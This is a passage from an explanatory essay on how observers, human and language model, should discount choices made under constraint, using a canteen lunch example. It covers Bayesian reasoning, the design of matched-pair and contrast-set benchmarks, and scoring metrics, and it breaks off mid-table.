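| Curry lovers who take soup | Soup lovers who take soup | If she takes soup, probability that she prefers soup | If she takes curry, probability that she prefers curry |
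|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no order) | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 98.8% | 0.66 | 0.976 |
| 80% | 99.7% | 0.555 | 0.985 |
| 95% | 99.94% | 0.513 | 0.987 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 0.502 | 0.988 |

Obeying an order that nearly everyone obeys gives almost as little evidence of a preference as not choosing a curry that is sold out. But the probability that the person prefers the option they were ordered to choose never falls below 0.5, however strong the order.

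The figures in the defiance column depend heavily on the assumption that pressure and preference add together. Suppose instead that the order makes 78% of workers obey regardless of which food they prefer and leaves the rest as free as on any other day. Curry lovers still take soup 80% of the time and soup lovers 98% of the time, so the probability that a worker who takes soup prefers it is still about 0.55. But anyone who takes curry must be one of the workers the order didn't affect, so her choice is only as strong evidence as a free one, and the probability that she prefers curry is 0.9 instead of 0.985. Two sensible observers could therefore agree about workers who obey but not about those who defy the order. Which observer is right depends on whether people who defy orders do so because they care about the food or because they ignore their boss.

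### What remains of the charge of bias

An observer who reasons correctly can still go wrong if he misjudges the pressure. Gilbert and Malone report that nearly three quarters of the students whom Sherman asked to predict their own behaviour said they would refuse to write the essay, although about two thirds of students complied. Suppose a colleague makes a similar mistake about the canteen and thinks that only 20% of curry lovers would obey the boss, when 80% would. If the worker takes soup, he will put the probability that she prefers it at 0.83 instead of 0.555. If she takes curry, he will put the probability that she prefers it at 0.944 instead of 0.985, because he thinks defiance is normal. He therefore infers too much from obedience and too little from defiance. Gilbert and Malone make this point about Milgram's experiments, where observers who expect most people to refuse will see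 nothing remarkable in those who did.

It is much less clear that people underestimate pressure in general. Morris and Larrick's readers expected more compliance than Sherman observed. In other experiments people overestimated pressure, for example by giving a watchful supervisor too much credit for an employee's honest work. Gilbert and Malone point out that social psychologists pick situations whose power will surprise people, so their experiments can't show how often such mistakes occur in everyday life.

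Walker and colleagues distinguish misjudging a particular situation from faulty reasoning, and this seems right. They concede, though, that the classic results don't rule out faulty reasoning. Readers might have believed that the instructions left the writer no choice and inferred an attitude anyway, and those two errors together would produce the pattern expected from sound reasoning. Morris and Larrick's version of the experiment is better evidence against faulty reasoning, because they asked readers what they believed about compliance. Walker and Vul did something similar in 2021 with a game of tossing coins into containers. One group estimated how many people would succeed with targets ranging from a shot glass to a paddling pool, and a second group's judgments of a player's skill matched the model's predictions from those estimates. But that experiment concerned skill, and observers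 may find it easier to allow for a small target than for a demanding boss.

The distracted viewers are harder to excuse, because memorising a list of topics doesn't change how nervous those topics make people. A viewer who thinks that talking about sexual fantasies is unnerving should allow for it whether or not she is busy. Walker and colleagues set such studies aside because, they argue, the studies presuppose a bias instead of testing for one. That is a fair reason not to treat them as evidence that attentive readers are biased, but it doesn't explain why distracted viewers made no allowance at all. Another study, *Correspondence Bias*, found that making information about the situation easier to process reduced the bias in the people most prone to it. Both results suggest that many observers know how to discount but fail to do so when it takes effort.

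A quiz experiment that Ross and two colleagues ran in 1977 is also hard to explain with the Bayesian defence. They randomly assigned people to be quizmasters or contestants, and the quizmasters wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge. The contestants failed most of the questions, and observers concluded that the quizmasters were brighter. Almost anyone would have failed in the contestants' place, so the observers should have almost entirely discounted those failures as evidence of ability. Walker and colleagues say that their model does not yet cover this case because it involves judging several people at once.

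## Building matched pairs that change one thing

A single answer about the worker's lunch can't show whether an observer discounts her choice as evidence of what she prefers. An observer who puts the chance that she prefers soup at 55% may have allowed for her boss's order, or may give cautious answers about everybody. A researcher can instead ask about a matched pair of scenarios, with the same worker, the same soup and nearly the same wording, that differ in one fact: whether the curry was available, what she knew about it, or whether anyone was pressuring her. The gap between the two answers measures how much that fact matters to the observer.

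It is better if each observer sees only one scenario from each pair. In a study by Amemiya and colleagues, children noticed constraints more easily after hearing about people who chose freely, so seeing both scenarios could make an observer look more careful than usual. Researchers can give the two scenarios to different groups of people, or to a language model in separate conversations.

### From minimal pairs to contrast sets

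Linguists have long compared pairs of words that differ in one sound. "Pat" and "bat" mean different things, so English speakers must treat their first sounds as distinct. Computer scientists later used the same idea to test software. In the Winograd schemas that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase.

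*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends such edits for language tests in general. Test sets often contain accidental patterns that let a program score well without the ability being tested. In one well-known set of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared when one sentence followed from the other. Gardner and colleagues therefore had the people who built a test edit its items slightly by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. One item describes Tom as a dissolute alcoholic, so "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. In the edited version he keeps very healthy habits, and the same answer becomes unlikely.

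Let x be the original item, x′ an edited item with correct answer y′, d a measure of how different two items are, and ε a small limit. A contrast set C(x) is then any sample from the items close to x:

$$C(x) \subseteq \{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

Nobody has a good formula for the distance d between two texts, so experts judge what counts as a small edit. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it answers every member correctly. Across ten datasets, models did up to 25% worse on the edited items than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing the edits, because the edits would then target that model's quirks. They also warn that failing a contrast set is more informative than passing one, since no set covers every nearby case.

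Changing one word can expose a failure. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models rated 30 published moral scenarios much as people did. But people rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as far less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, while the four models in the experiment, all now old, rated the two about equally.

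A test of discounting needs edits that should leave the answer unchanged as well as edits that should change it. With only the second kind, a system that lowered its estimate whenever anything about the lunch sounded unusual would do well. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses four versions of each of its 50 stories. In each story, a character sees an object in one place, and the object then moves to one of two other places, with or without her seeing. Her belief should follow the object if she sees the move, and otherwise should be the same wherever the object went.

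GPT-4o, a model from 2024, always gave the object's true location and answered 57% of the questions about the character's belief correctly, but it got all four belief questions right in only 6% of the stories. The researchers also tested their own system after switching off the part that tracks what each character has seen. It answered both visible versions correctly in every story, but both hidden versions in only 12%, and all its mistakes on the hidden versions named the object's true location. With that part switched on, the system got all four right in 96% of the stories. A test using only the visible versions would have given the system a perfect score even with that part switched off. In the canteen, the matching check is to replace the curry with salad at a hatch the worker doesn't know about, which should not affect the answer.

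### The full set for one lunch

Every version of the lunch story can open with the same sentences. A woman goes to the canteen at noon and has to eat there because her shift lasts until evening. Half the staff prefer the taste of soup to that of curry, and half prefer curry. One sentence then describes the circumstances, and the story ends with her coming back with soup. The question is how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that she prefers the taste of soup.

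Her long shift rules out skipping lunch. Because the staff are evenly split, every observer starts with the same prior. The word "taste" restricts the question to her partial preference, which excludes the boss's influence.

The probabilities below come from the same assumptions as before. Each type of worker takes her preferred dish 90% of the time when she is free to choose, and 80% of curry lovers obey the boss.

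| Version | The sentence that changes | Probability that she prefers soup |
|---|---|---|
| Free and informed | Soup and curry are on the counter, and she knows which is which. | 0.90 |
| Unavailable | Soup is on the counter, and the curry pot is empty. | 0.50 |
| Unaware | Soup is on the counter, and curry is at a new hatch she hasn't heard of. | 0.50 |
| Unsure | Soup and curry are in identical covered pots, and she can't tell which is which. | 0.50 |
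| Mistaken | Soup and curry are in covered pots, and the kitchen has swapped the labels without her knowing. | 0.10 |
| Pressured | Soup and curry are on the counter, and her boss has told her not to take the curry. | 0.555 |
| Unavailable and pressured | The curry pot is empty, and her boss has told her not to take the curry. | 0.50 |
| Mistaken and pressured | The kitchen has swapped the labels without her knowing, and her boss has told her not to take the curry. | 0.015 |
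| Pressure resisted | Soup and curry are on the counter, and her boss has told her not to take the soup. | 0.985 |

The answer should fall from its free-choice level to even odds when the curry is missing, she doesn't know about it, or she can't tell the pots apart. It should fall most of the way to even odds when she is following an order, and below even odds when the labels are swapped, since she meant to take curry.

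A system that subtracted a fixed amount for each complication would get the combinations wrong. Once the curry pot is empty, the order makes no difference. When the labels are swapped, adding the order makes her choice stronger evidence that she prefers curry, because she disobeyed her boss to take the pot marked "curry". Ignorance can also restore evidence that unavailability would have removed. If the observer hears her ask for soup before she learns that the curry has sold out, the answer should go back up to 0.90.

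The version in which she resists pressure differs from the ordinary pressured version by one word, "soup" instead of "curry". The two have the same length and mention the same kind of order, but the answer should rise when she resists and fall when she complies. If orders simply work on some people and have no effect on the rest, resisting should not raise the answer. A fair test can therefore penalise an observer whose answer falls when she resists, but not one whose answer stays the same. A version in which she fetches the soup from another building makes a similar pair, since the effort should also raise the answer.

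### Pairs in which nothing should change

A system could get many of these versions roughly right by lowering its answer whenever the text contained "empty", "without her knowing" or "boss". Control pairs detect this shortcut by keeping the cue but making it irrelevant. Suppose the counter also has tripe, which soup lovers and curry lovers dislike equally. If the tripe pot is empty, the answer should stay at 0.90, even though the sentence differs from the one about the empty curry pot by only one word.

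In the control for ignorance, the worker can be wrong about something that doesn't affect her choice, such as whether the canteen's trays are new. In the control for pressure, her boss can tell her not to take the curry after she has finished her soup. The order can't influence a choice she has already made, so the answer should again stay at 0.90. Each control has a matching case in the main set that uses the same cue. An observer succeeds only if it changes its answer for the main case but not for the control.

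### When one edit changes two facts

Changing one sentence can change more than one relevant thing. The most obvious problem is cue words, which can be subtler than "forced". *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models on 12 stories in which one character moves another's belongings. Each story had 16 versions, which varied whether the owner saw the move and whether the question said that she "thinks" the object is in a certain place or "goes to get" it from there. "Thinks" made the models more accurate when the owner's belief was false and less accurate when it was true. The researchers suggest that writers tend to use "thinks" when a belief may be wrong, and they cite evidence that the word affects people similarly.

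Writing that the worker "thinks" the left pot holds curry hints that it doesn't. One remedy is to state only events, for example that the kitchen swapped the labels at eleven and she arrived at noon. Another is to use cue words such as "forced" equally often in every condition. The free-choice version might then mention that roadworks forced her to take a different bus.

The order of mention in a story can also matter. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes stories designed to defeat models that simply copy, repeat the most recent item or follow a familiar plot. In the lunch set, soup can come first in half the versions and curry in the other half.

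The pressured version is also longer than the free one and has an extra character. Adding a neutral clause of the same length to the free version fixes both problems. For example, the boss can tell her that the lift is working again.

A constraint may itself hint at her tastes, for example if a ban applies only to her or she has missed a hatch for months. The researcher can avoid this by giving the constraint a cause unrelated to her, such as an order to all staff or a hatch that opened that morning. To check whether this worked, the researcher can leave out the sentence about what she took and ask the same question. Observers should then answer 50 in every version. If they answer 40 after reading only about the ban, the ban itself suggests something about her tastes, and the researcher should measure the effect of her choice from 40.

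Pressure may suggest that a dish is unpopular. Observers might assume that the boss pays people to take soup because nobody wants it, or bans curry because it is bad. To avoid this, the scenario can have him toss a coin to decide which dish to ban. Swapping the roles of soup and curry in half the sets also stops observers' own views about the dishes from affecting the average.

Misinformation can effectively remove an option. If a sign wrongly says that the curry has sold out and the worker believes it, her taking soup is no more evidence of a preference than if the sign were right. The probability is 0.50, whereas with the swapped labels it is 0.10. Averaging the two cases because both involve a false belief would give a number that describes neither. It is better to sort the versions by what she thought she could take. The false sign is then a useful control for an accurate one, because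 the two answers should match, and they won't if an observer considers only what was really in the kitchen.

### Writing pairs from a template

Gardner and colleagues estimate that one person could edit 1,000 items by hand in about a week for many of the tests they studied, but a template makes it easier to keep hundreds of stories consistent. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) uses a template to build BigToM, a test named after theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. The template has a slot for each part of a story, including a character's desire, what she sees, an event that changes the situation, and a sentence in which she does or doesn't notice the event.

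In one story, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, which a colleague then swaps for almond milk. Her belief about what is in the jug is true if she sees the swap and false if she doesn't. GPT-4 filled in 200 templates, and the researchers combined the parts of each in 25 ways to make 5,000 items. In some controls, an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, replaces the swap.

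Some questions ask what Noor will believe or do, given what she saw. Others describe what she does and ask what she must have believed, which is closer to inferring a preference from a choice. People found the second kind harder, answering 82% correctly for true beliefs and 72% for false ones. A model received credit for a false belief only if it also got the true-belief twin right, because a model that missed the swap would otherwise get the false-belief version right by accident. Without a worked example, GPT-4 got both twins right at least 90% of the time when predicting Noor's belief from what she saw, but only 40% of the time when inferring her belief from her actions.

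BigToM states Noor's desire and asks about her belief, while the lunch set needs to state the chooser's belief and ask about her desire. A similar template would work, with slots for what is on offer, what the chooser knows and who is pressuring her. Gandhi and colleagues report common-sense errors in about 3% of the BigToM stories and similar sentence structure across them. They also tested whether GPT-4 had an advantage because it had written the stories, and found that it scored about as well on a set written by another model, Claude 2. For preference pairs, the greater risk may be cue words, since a model filling a slot called "pressure" could easily write "forced".

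### Ullman's small alterations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took a similar approach to the control pairs above. He altered two stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, each in four ways. In one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. In the other, John leaves a cat in a basket, Mark moves it to a box while John is out, and John still thinks the cat is in the basket. Most of the alterations remove the character's ignorance but leave the rest of the story much the same.

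| Story | Alteration | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Bag | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Bag | A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark tells John that he will move the cat | 97% |
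| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved it | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a program gets 100 simple multiplications right and then fails completely at 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. He also had to correct one of his own results because a stray double space in the text had apparently flipped a follow-up answer about the transparent bag. Matched pairs therefore need to keep the spacing the same, as well as any wording that isn't being tested.

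It is less clear what the models lacked. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story one step at a time and concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Gandhi and colleagues found that GPT-4 made fewer of these mistakes when the story said the character could see through the object. A model could lack this common sense about seeing and still understand how beliefs depend on what people see. In the canteen, an observer might similarly fail to realise that an empty pot means no curry. A separate question about what she could have taken would reveal this mistake.

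Newer models do much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote two new stories for each of seven of Ullman's alterations and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. The models passed most of them, and Claude did better when it reasoned before answering. But none got full marks when an object moved between transparent containers or from the top of one container to the top of another. In one of these stories, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called it a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The intended answer, the suitcase, is right only if Adu glances round the room first, which is reasonable to expect but not certain. The study used only 14 stories, and stronger models are now available, so it is weak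 evidence about what current systems can do.

de Haan and colleagues also compile results for models from 2024 and early 2025, which scored between 94% and 99% on a corrected version of BigToM. On a reworded version of an older test, however, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting got 99.5% of the false-belief questions right and only 28.5% of the true-belief ones. It apparently expected characters to be mistaken even when they weren't. The equivalent fault in preference inference would be to discount free choices, which is why every set needs a free and informed version.

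### Text, grids and video

Text can express every condition in the lunch set, but it introduces cue words. A gridworld, in which an agent moves around a small map like the one with the food trucks, avoids them. A wall can make an option unreachable or hide it from view, and each step can carry a fixed penalty, so a Bayesian model can calculate the right answer for exactly the scene that observers see. Pressure is harder to draw, because a boss's order would probably need a caption, which would reintroduce cue words.

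Video is closer to what people see in daily life, but two takes of the same scene also differ in tone and gesture. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) avoids this by using an interactive game whose story branches into different outcomes, with the differences recorded in the game's data. Models did fairly well on basic social understanding but struggled to identify what had caused an event and what would have happened otherwise. Plausible but wrong cues could mislead them. The scenes all come from one game whose main characters are androids, so the results may not apply to people in a canteen.

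Neither text nor images are consistently easier for models. *CogGym* (2026) repeats published experiments with new participants and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scores how well each fits the human data, with 1 being a perfect match. The model scored 0.39 to 0.95 in five text experiments and 0.35 to 0.84 in five image experiments. In the one video experiment, it scored 0.66, while the new participants scored 0.92.

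### Published experiments as training data

Ullman pointed out that future models can learn a set of variations once it is published. Language models' training data already includes descriptions of many psychology experiments. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models could recall items from published questionnaires, score them and adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model would probably associate a story about an assigned essay on Castro with Jones and Harris, and its answer might then reflect fifty years of textbooks on the correspondence bias.

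Knowing about an experiment can also make a model's predictions less accurate. In a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot used a moved-object story with four containers. People estimated a 59–71% chance, depending on the version, that the character would look where she had left the object. When asked to predict people's answers, GPT-5 predicted 80–85%. About half of its reasoning records cited research findings, mostly from simpler experiments with two containers. Researchers who want a model's own inference about the worker should therefore ask for it separately from what most people would say.

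Naming an experiment in the prompt can change the result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which covers 41,904 trials, reports that some classic effects appeared in language models only when the prompt named the experiment. A researcher can check for this with another matched pair of prompts that differ only in whether they name the experiment.

To check directly for memorised text, Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of two open model families and confirmed that their stories weren't in it. Most commercial models' training data can't be searched, so researchers instead test whether a model can pick out the original wording from altered copies. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) used this test on descriptions of places. GPT-6 Luna favoured the original wording for 47.2% of the published descriptions, above the 25% expected from guessing. But it did so for the same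 share of unpublished descriptions, so it was probably responding to style rather than memory. Builders of a preference set can keep some of their scenarios unpublished to make the same kind of comparison.

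## Scoring degrees of discounting

Marking each answer right or wrong is the simplest way to score these scenarios, but it works badly for discounting because an observer should usually infer less from a pressured choice, and seldom nothing. When the worker obeys her boss, the probability that she prefers soup is 0.555. If the question is which dish she probably prefers, "soup" is correct both here and when she chose freely, so an observer who ignores the order gets full marks. If the marking scheme rewards "can't tell" instead, an observer who treats every order like an empty pot and infers nothing gets full marks. That observer would also say "can't tell" about an order that only half of curry lovers obey, where the probability that she prefers soup is 0.66.

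Marking answers against what this particular woman really likes is no better. A perfect observer who answers "soup" because its probability is 0.555 will be wrong in more than four cases out of ten. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) therefore measures both how often a language model that recommends options to users agrees with an ideal Bayesian assistant and how often it picks what the user actually chose. Even the ideal assistant sometimes gets the user's choice wrong.

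### The discount index

A graded score can use the shift in log odds that a choice produces, meaning the observer's log odds after seeing the choice minus the log odds before. The discount index compares this shift under a constraint with the shift from the same choice when it is free and informed:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{shift when constrained}}{\text{shift when free and informed}}$$

Freely choosing soup at lunch shifts the log odds of a soup preference by 2.20, while choosing it on the boss's order shifts them by 0.22. The discounting index is therefore 1 − 0.22/2.20, or 0.90.

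| Version of the lunch | Probability that she prefers soup | Shift in log odds | Discount index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told not to take soup, takes it anyway | 0.985 | 4.17 | −0.90 |
| Free and informed | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Told not to take curry | 0.555 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Curry sold out | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Labels swapped | 0.10 | −2.20 | 2 |

An index above 1 means that the choice is evidence for the opposite preference, and a negative index means that the circumstances strengthen the evidence. Log odds are better than percentage points because the shift in log odds doesn't depend on the prior. In percentage points, the same order at the same lunch would remove 86% of the inference if half the staff preferred soup and 92% if a fifth did.

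The index is unreliable when the free choice hardly shifts the observer's opinion. Suppose someone starts at 50% and moves only to 52% after a free choice. Answers of 50%, 51% and 53% to the pressured version give indexes of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. If the free choice doesn't move the observer at all, the formula divides by zero. It is safer to average the shifts over many stories, then divide one average by the other. Researchers should also report the free shift. An observer who answers 60% to the free version and 51% to the pressured one has an index of 0.90, as in the table, but infers far too little from both.

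Answers of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem, because their log odds are infinite. When Vitali and Banaji asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet what share of nurses perform surgery, the models answered exactly 0% in at least 99% of trials (*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, 2026). One remedy is to replace extreme answers with less extreme ones. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tested seven recent models' probability judgments, changed answers below 1% to 1% and answers above 99% to 99%. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 9.6% of answers were at or beyond these limits, but moving the limits did not change the conclusions.

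### How the normative reference moves

An observer's index means little without a target to compare it with. One possible target is the normative reference, the answer that a stated Bayesian model gives for the scenario. In the case of the boss's order, that answer depends mainly on how many curry lovers would obey.

| Curry lovers who obey | Probability that she prefers soup | Target index |
|---|---|---|
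| 20% | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 67% | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.555 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.513 | 0.98 |

Researchers who guess the compliance rate may guess badly. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for an experimenter to search in another room, and 100 of 103 did. Most of those who only imagined the request thought a reasonable person would refuse. If 97% of curry lovers would obey the boss but a researcher assumed 20%, the researcher would set the target index at 0.29 instead of 0.99 and give the most accurate observers the lowest scores.

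The index also depends on how consistently people are assumed to choose what they prefer. If they take their preferred dish only 70% of the time when free to choose, the answer to the pressured version barely changes, from 0.555 to 0.54. But the index falls from 0.90 to 0.79, because the free choice is weaker evidence of preference, so the order has less evidence to remove.

A researcher can set the correct degree of discounting by stating the rate in the story, for example that 80% of the staff who prefer curry obeyed the last such order. But this turns a test of social judgment into arithmetic. When the text gave every probability, all seven of Potash's models solved simple problems almost exactly, and they were mostly less consistent when words such as "usually" replaced the numbers.

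### What a human reference needs

The other target is the human reference, the distribution of people's answers to the same scenario. Researchers have to collect these answers because a test's official answers can be a poor guide to them. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people items from nine published tests, most of them about social or moral judgment. People agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average. One item asked whether "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was a supportive remark. The official answer was no, but people's ratings averaged 69 out of 100, where 100 meant definitely supportive.

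Those ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If opinions about the worker varied as much, the average of ten people's answers would have a standard error of about 7 points, more than the 5.5-point difference between the boss's order and a sold-out curry. A researcher would need roughly 120 raters for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Fewer raters may be enough for other purposes. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, took sentence pairs with labels from 100 people each and trained models on the labels of smaller groups. About 10 raters per pair were enough for a model to learn roughly how people's answers divided, but learning which pairs people disagreed about took 20 to 50. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ for other tasks.

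Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement among raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses it to sort questions. The model's target is the majority answer on questions where people agree and the whole distribution of answers where they don't. A single alpha for an entire test can mislead, so *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorts items by how far raters agreed and scores each group separately. It also compares a model's agreement with the raters to one held-out rater's agreement with the rest, which is a fair standard for the lunch stories too.

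The whole distribution matters because the average may not match any rater's answer. Suppose half the raters ignore the boss's order and answer 90, while the other half treat it as leaving her no choice and answer 50. The average is 70, so a model that always answers 70 matches the average but no individual rater. The Wasserstein distance, one of the measures Ying and colleagues recommend, measures this mismatch. It is the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, which is 20 points here. A split like this is quite possible, since readers of the assigned pro-Castro exam essay disagreed about its writer far more than readers of the other essays did.

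### When the two references differ

Suppose people's answers to the boss's order average 0.60, while the normative reference is 0.555. The case for using the normative reference is that people make mistakes, and a system that orders food for the worker should not copy them. For example, it should not copy the distracted viewers who ignored the embarrassing topics they were memorising. Ying and colleagues favour human references for subjective questions, but they accept that reproducing human errors may be counterproductive where a standard of correctness exists.

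The normative reference is only as good as its assumptions, which is a reason to use the human reference instead. Raters may know more about bosses than the researcher does, and an answer of 0.60 is exactly right if 67% of curry lovers would obey. If the question is whether a system infers preferences as people do, people's answers are the target by definition, even when they are mistaken.

Researchers can resolve much of this conflict by also asking raters how many people would obey, as Morris and Larrick did with the Castro essays. If the raters' conclusions follow from their own estimates, the dispute is about the compliance rate, which researchers can measure. Otherwise, the raters are reasoning badly. In that case, the normative reference seems the better target for any system that will act on its inferences, provided that the reference's compliance rate comes from data.

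### Checking a system against its own estimates

The same questions make a test that needs neither reference. A researcher asks the system how likely the worker is to prefer soup before she chooses, how many soup lovers and how many curry lovers would take soup in her situation, and how likely she is to prefer soup once she has taken it. By Bayes' rule, the answers should satisfy

$$\operatorname{logit} P(S \mid c) - \operatorname{logit} P(S) = \ln \frac{P(c \mid S)}{P(c \mid \text{not } S)}$$

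where S means that she prefers soup, c is her taking it, and logit means log odds. Suppose a system starts at 50% and estimates that 98% of soup lovers and 70% of curry lovers would take soup under the order. The ratio is 1.4, so it should conclude that she prefers soup with a probability of 0.58. If it answers 0.58, it is coherent, although it expects less obedience than the normative reference assumes. If it answers 0.80, it has not used its own estimates.

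*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a precondition for comparing a language model with a Bayesian reference, since inconsistent answers don't amount to one set of beliefs. Each question should go in a separate conversation, because earlier questions can affect later answers. Vitali and Banaji asked all their questions in the same conversation. They described a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and then said that one of the two had performed surgery. In all 210 sessions where Claude had already estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, it gave a 100% chance that this person was the doctor. When those estimates came last, its median answer was 95%.

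Potash used separate conversations and a related rule. The probability that a factory will close, for example, should equal the average of two estimates, one assuming that a certain newspaper is careful and one assuming that it is careless, weighted by how likely each assumption is. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers missed this equality by 0.08 in log odds, Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.12 and Claude Haiku 5.5's by 0.37. Haiku's error is larger than the entire shift of 0.22 that the worker's obedience should produce, so a single answer from it about a strong order is nearly useless.

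Averaging answers over several wordings of the question helps with some models. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both missed by 0.26, but GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording, while much of Gemini's inconsistency persisted under every wording. Within each of the seven models, the most inconsistent answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as coherent ones. A coherence check can therefore flag suspect answers about the worker even when the compliance rate is unknown.

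A system can be coherent and still be wrong. One that estimates that only 20% of curry lovers would obey, and so puts the probability at 0.83, passes the check. So does one that answers 50% to every question. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, rejected a score based on the size of the inconsistency for this reason. A model that spreads its probability evenly over everything never updates, and its own estimates never imply that it should. Including the free lunch reveals the problem, because such a system would have to estimate that curry lovers take soup as often as soup lovers do.

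### What each metric misses

After choosing a target, the researcher must choose how to measure a system's distance from it. Rank correlation measures how closely the system's ordering of the scenarios matches the reference ordering. Absolute error is the average gap between its answers and the reference. Calibration measures how closely its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, if a well-calibrated system gives each worker in a group a 70% chance of preferring soup, about 70% of them will prefer it. The table compares three invented systems with the normative reference.

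| | Reference | Halves every discount | Nearly right | Always 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and informed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Order that 50% of curry lovers obey | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Order that 80% of curry lovers obey | 0.555 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Curry sold out | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Labels swapped | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.90 | undefined |
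| Average absolute error | | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The system that halves every discount has a perfect rank correlation, even though it gives a 75% chance that the worker prefers soup when there was nothing else to eat. The nearly right system scores lower because it puts two close cases in the wrong order. Rankings record only order, so the 0.98 correlation between students' rankings and the inverse model in the candy experiment is good evidence that the students ordered the choices correctly, but not that they discounted by the right amount.

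Absolute error separates the nearly right system from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish a system that discounts too little from one that never changes its answer. Calibration is worse in this respect. If the five versions are equally common, about 54% of all these workers prefer soup, so the system that always answers 0.54 is perfectly calibrated even though it ignores the circumstances. Calibration does detect the error in the system that halves every discount, because only 55.5% of the workers prefer soup when it answers 0.77.

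Plotting each system's shifts in log odds against the reference shifts shows the problem more directly. The slope is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for the one that halves every discount. Imran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared small language models' updates with those implied by the models' own likelihoods. The correlation was as high as 0.74, but the slope was below 0.5 for every model they tabulated, so the models typically changed their estimates less than half as much as they should have. These models had at most 15 billion parameters and no training as chatbots, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

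The usual calibration measure counts the majority answer as the truth, which is a problem when the reference is a set of human answers. If 62% of raters give one answer and a model gives it a probability of 62%, the model matches the raters exactly but is scored as underconfident. Kohli instead uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the shares of people giving each answer.

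### Similar verdicts, different motives

Research on moral judgment shows that a model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ from them in most situations. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes a 2023 comparison in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. A later study compared two older OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings again correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. One of the models used only nine different scores.

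In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) examined what observers infer about a person's motives, which is closer to inferring a preference. In their story, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher compared these ratings with those of 125 people who had read the same story. They also used a second group of 742 people, who had read a slightly different version.

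Across the four versions, the models' average character ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the 125 people. The motives looked quite different. The table shows how much average ratings rose when the doctor reported the fraud in any way.

| | People | Five models |
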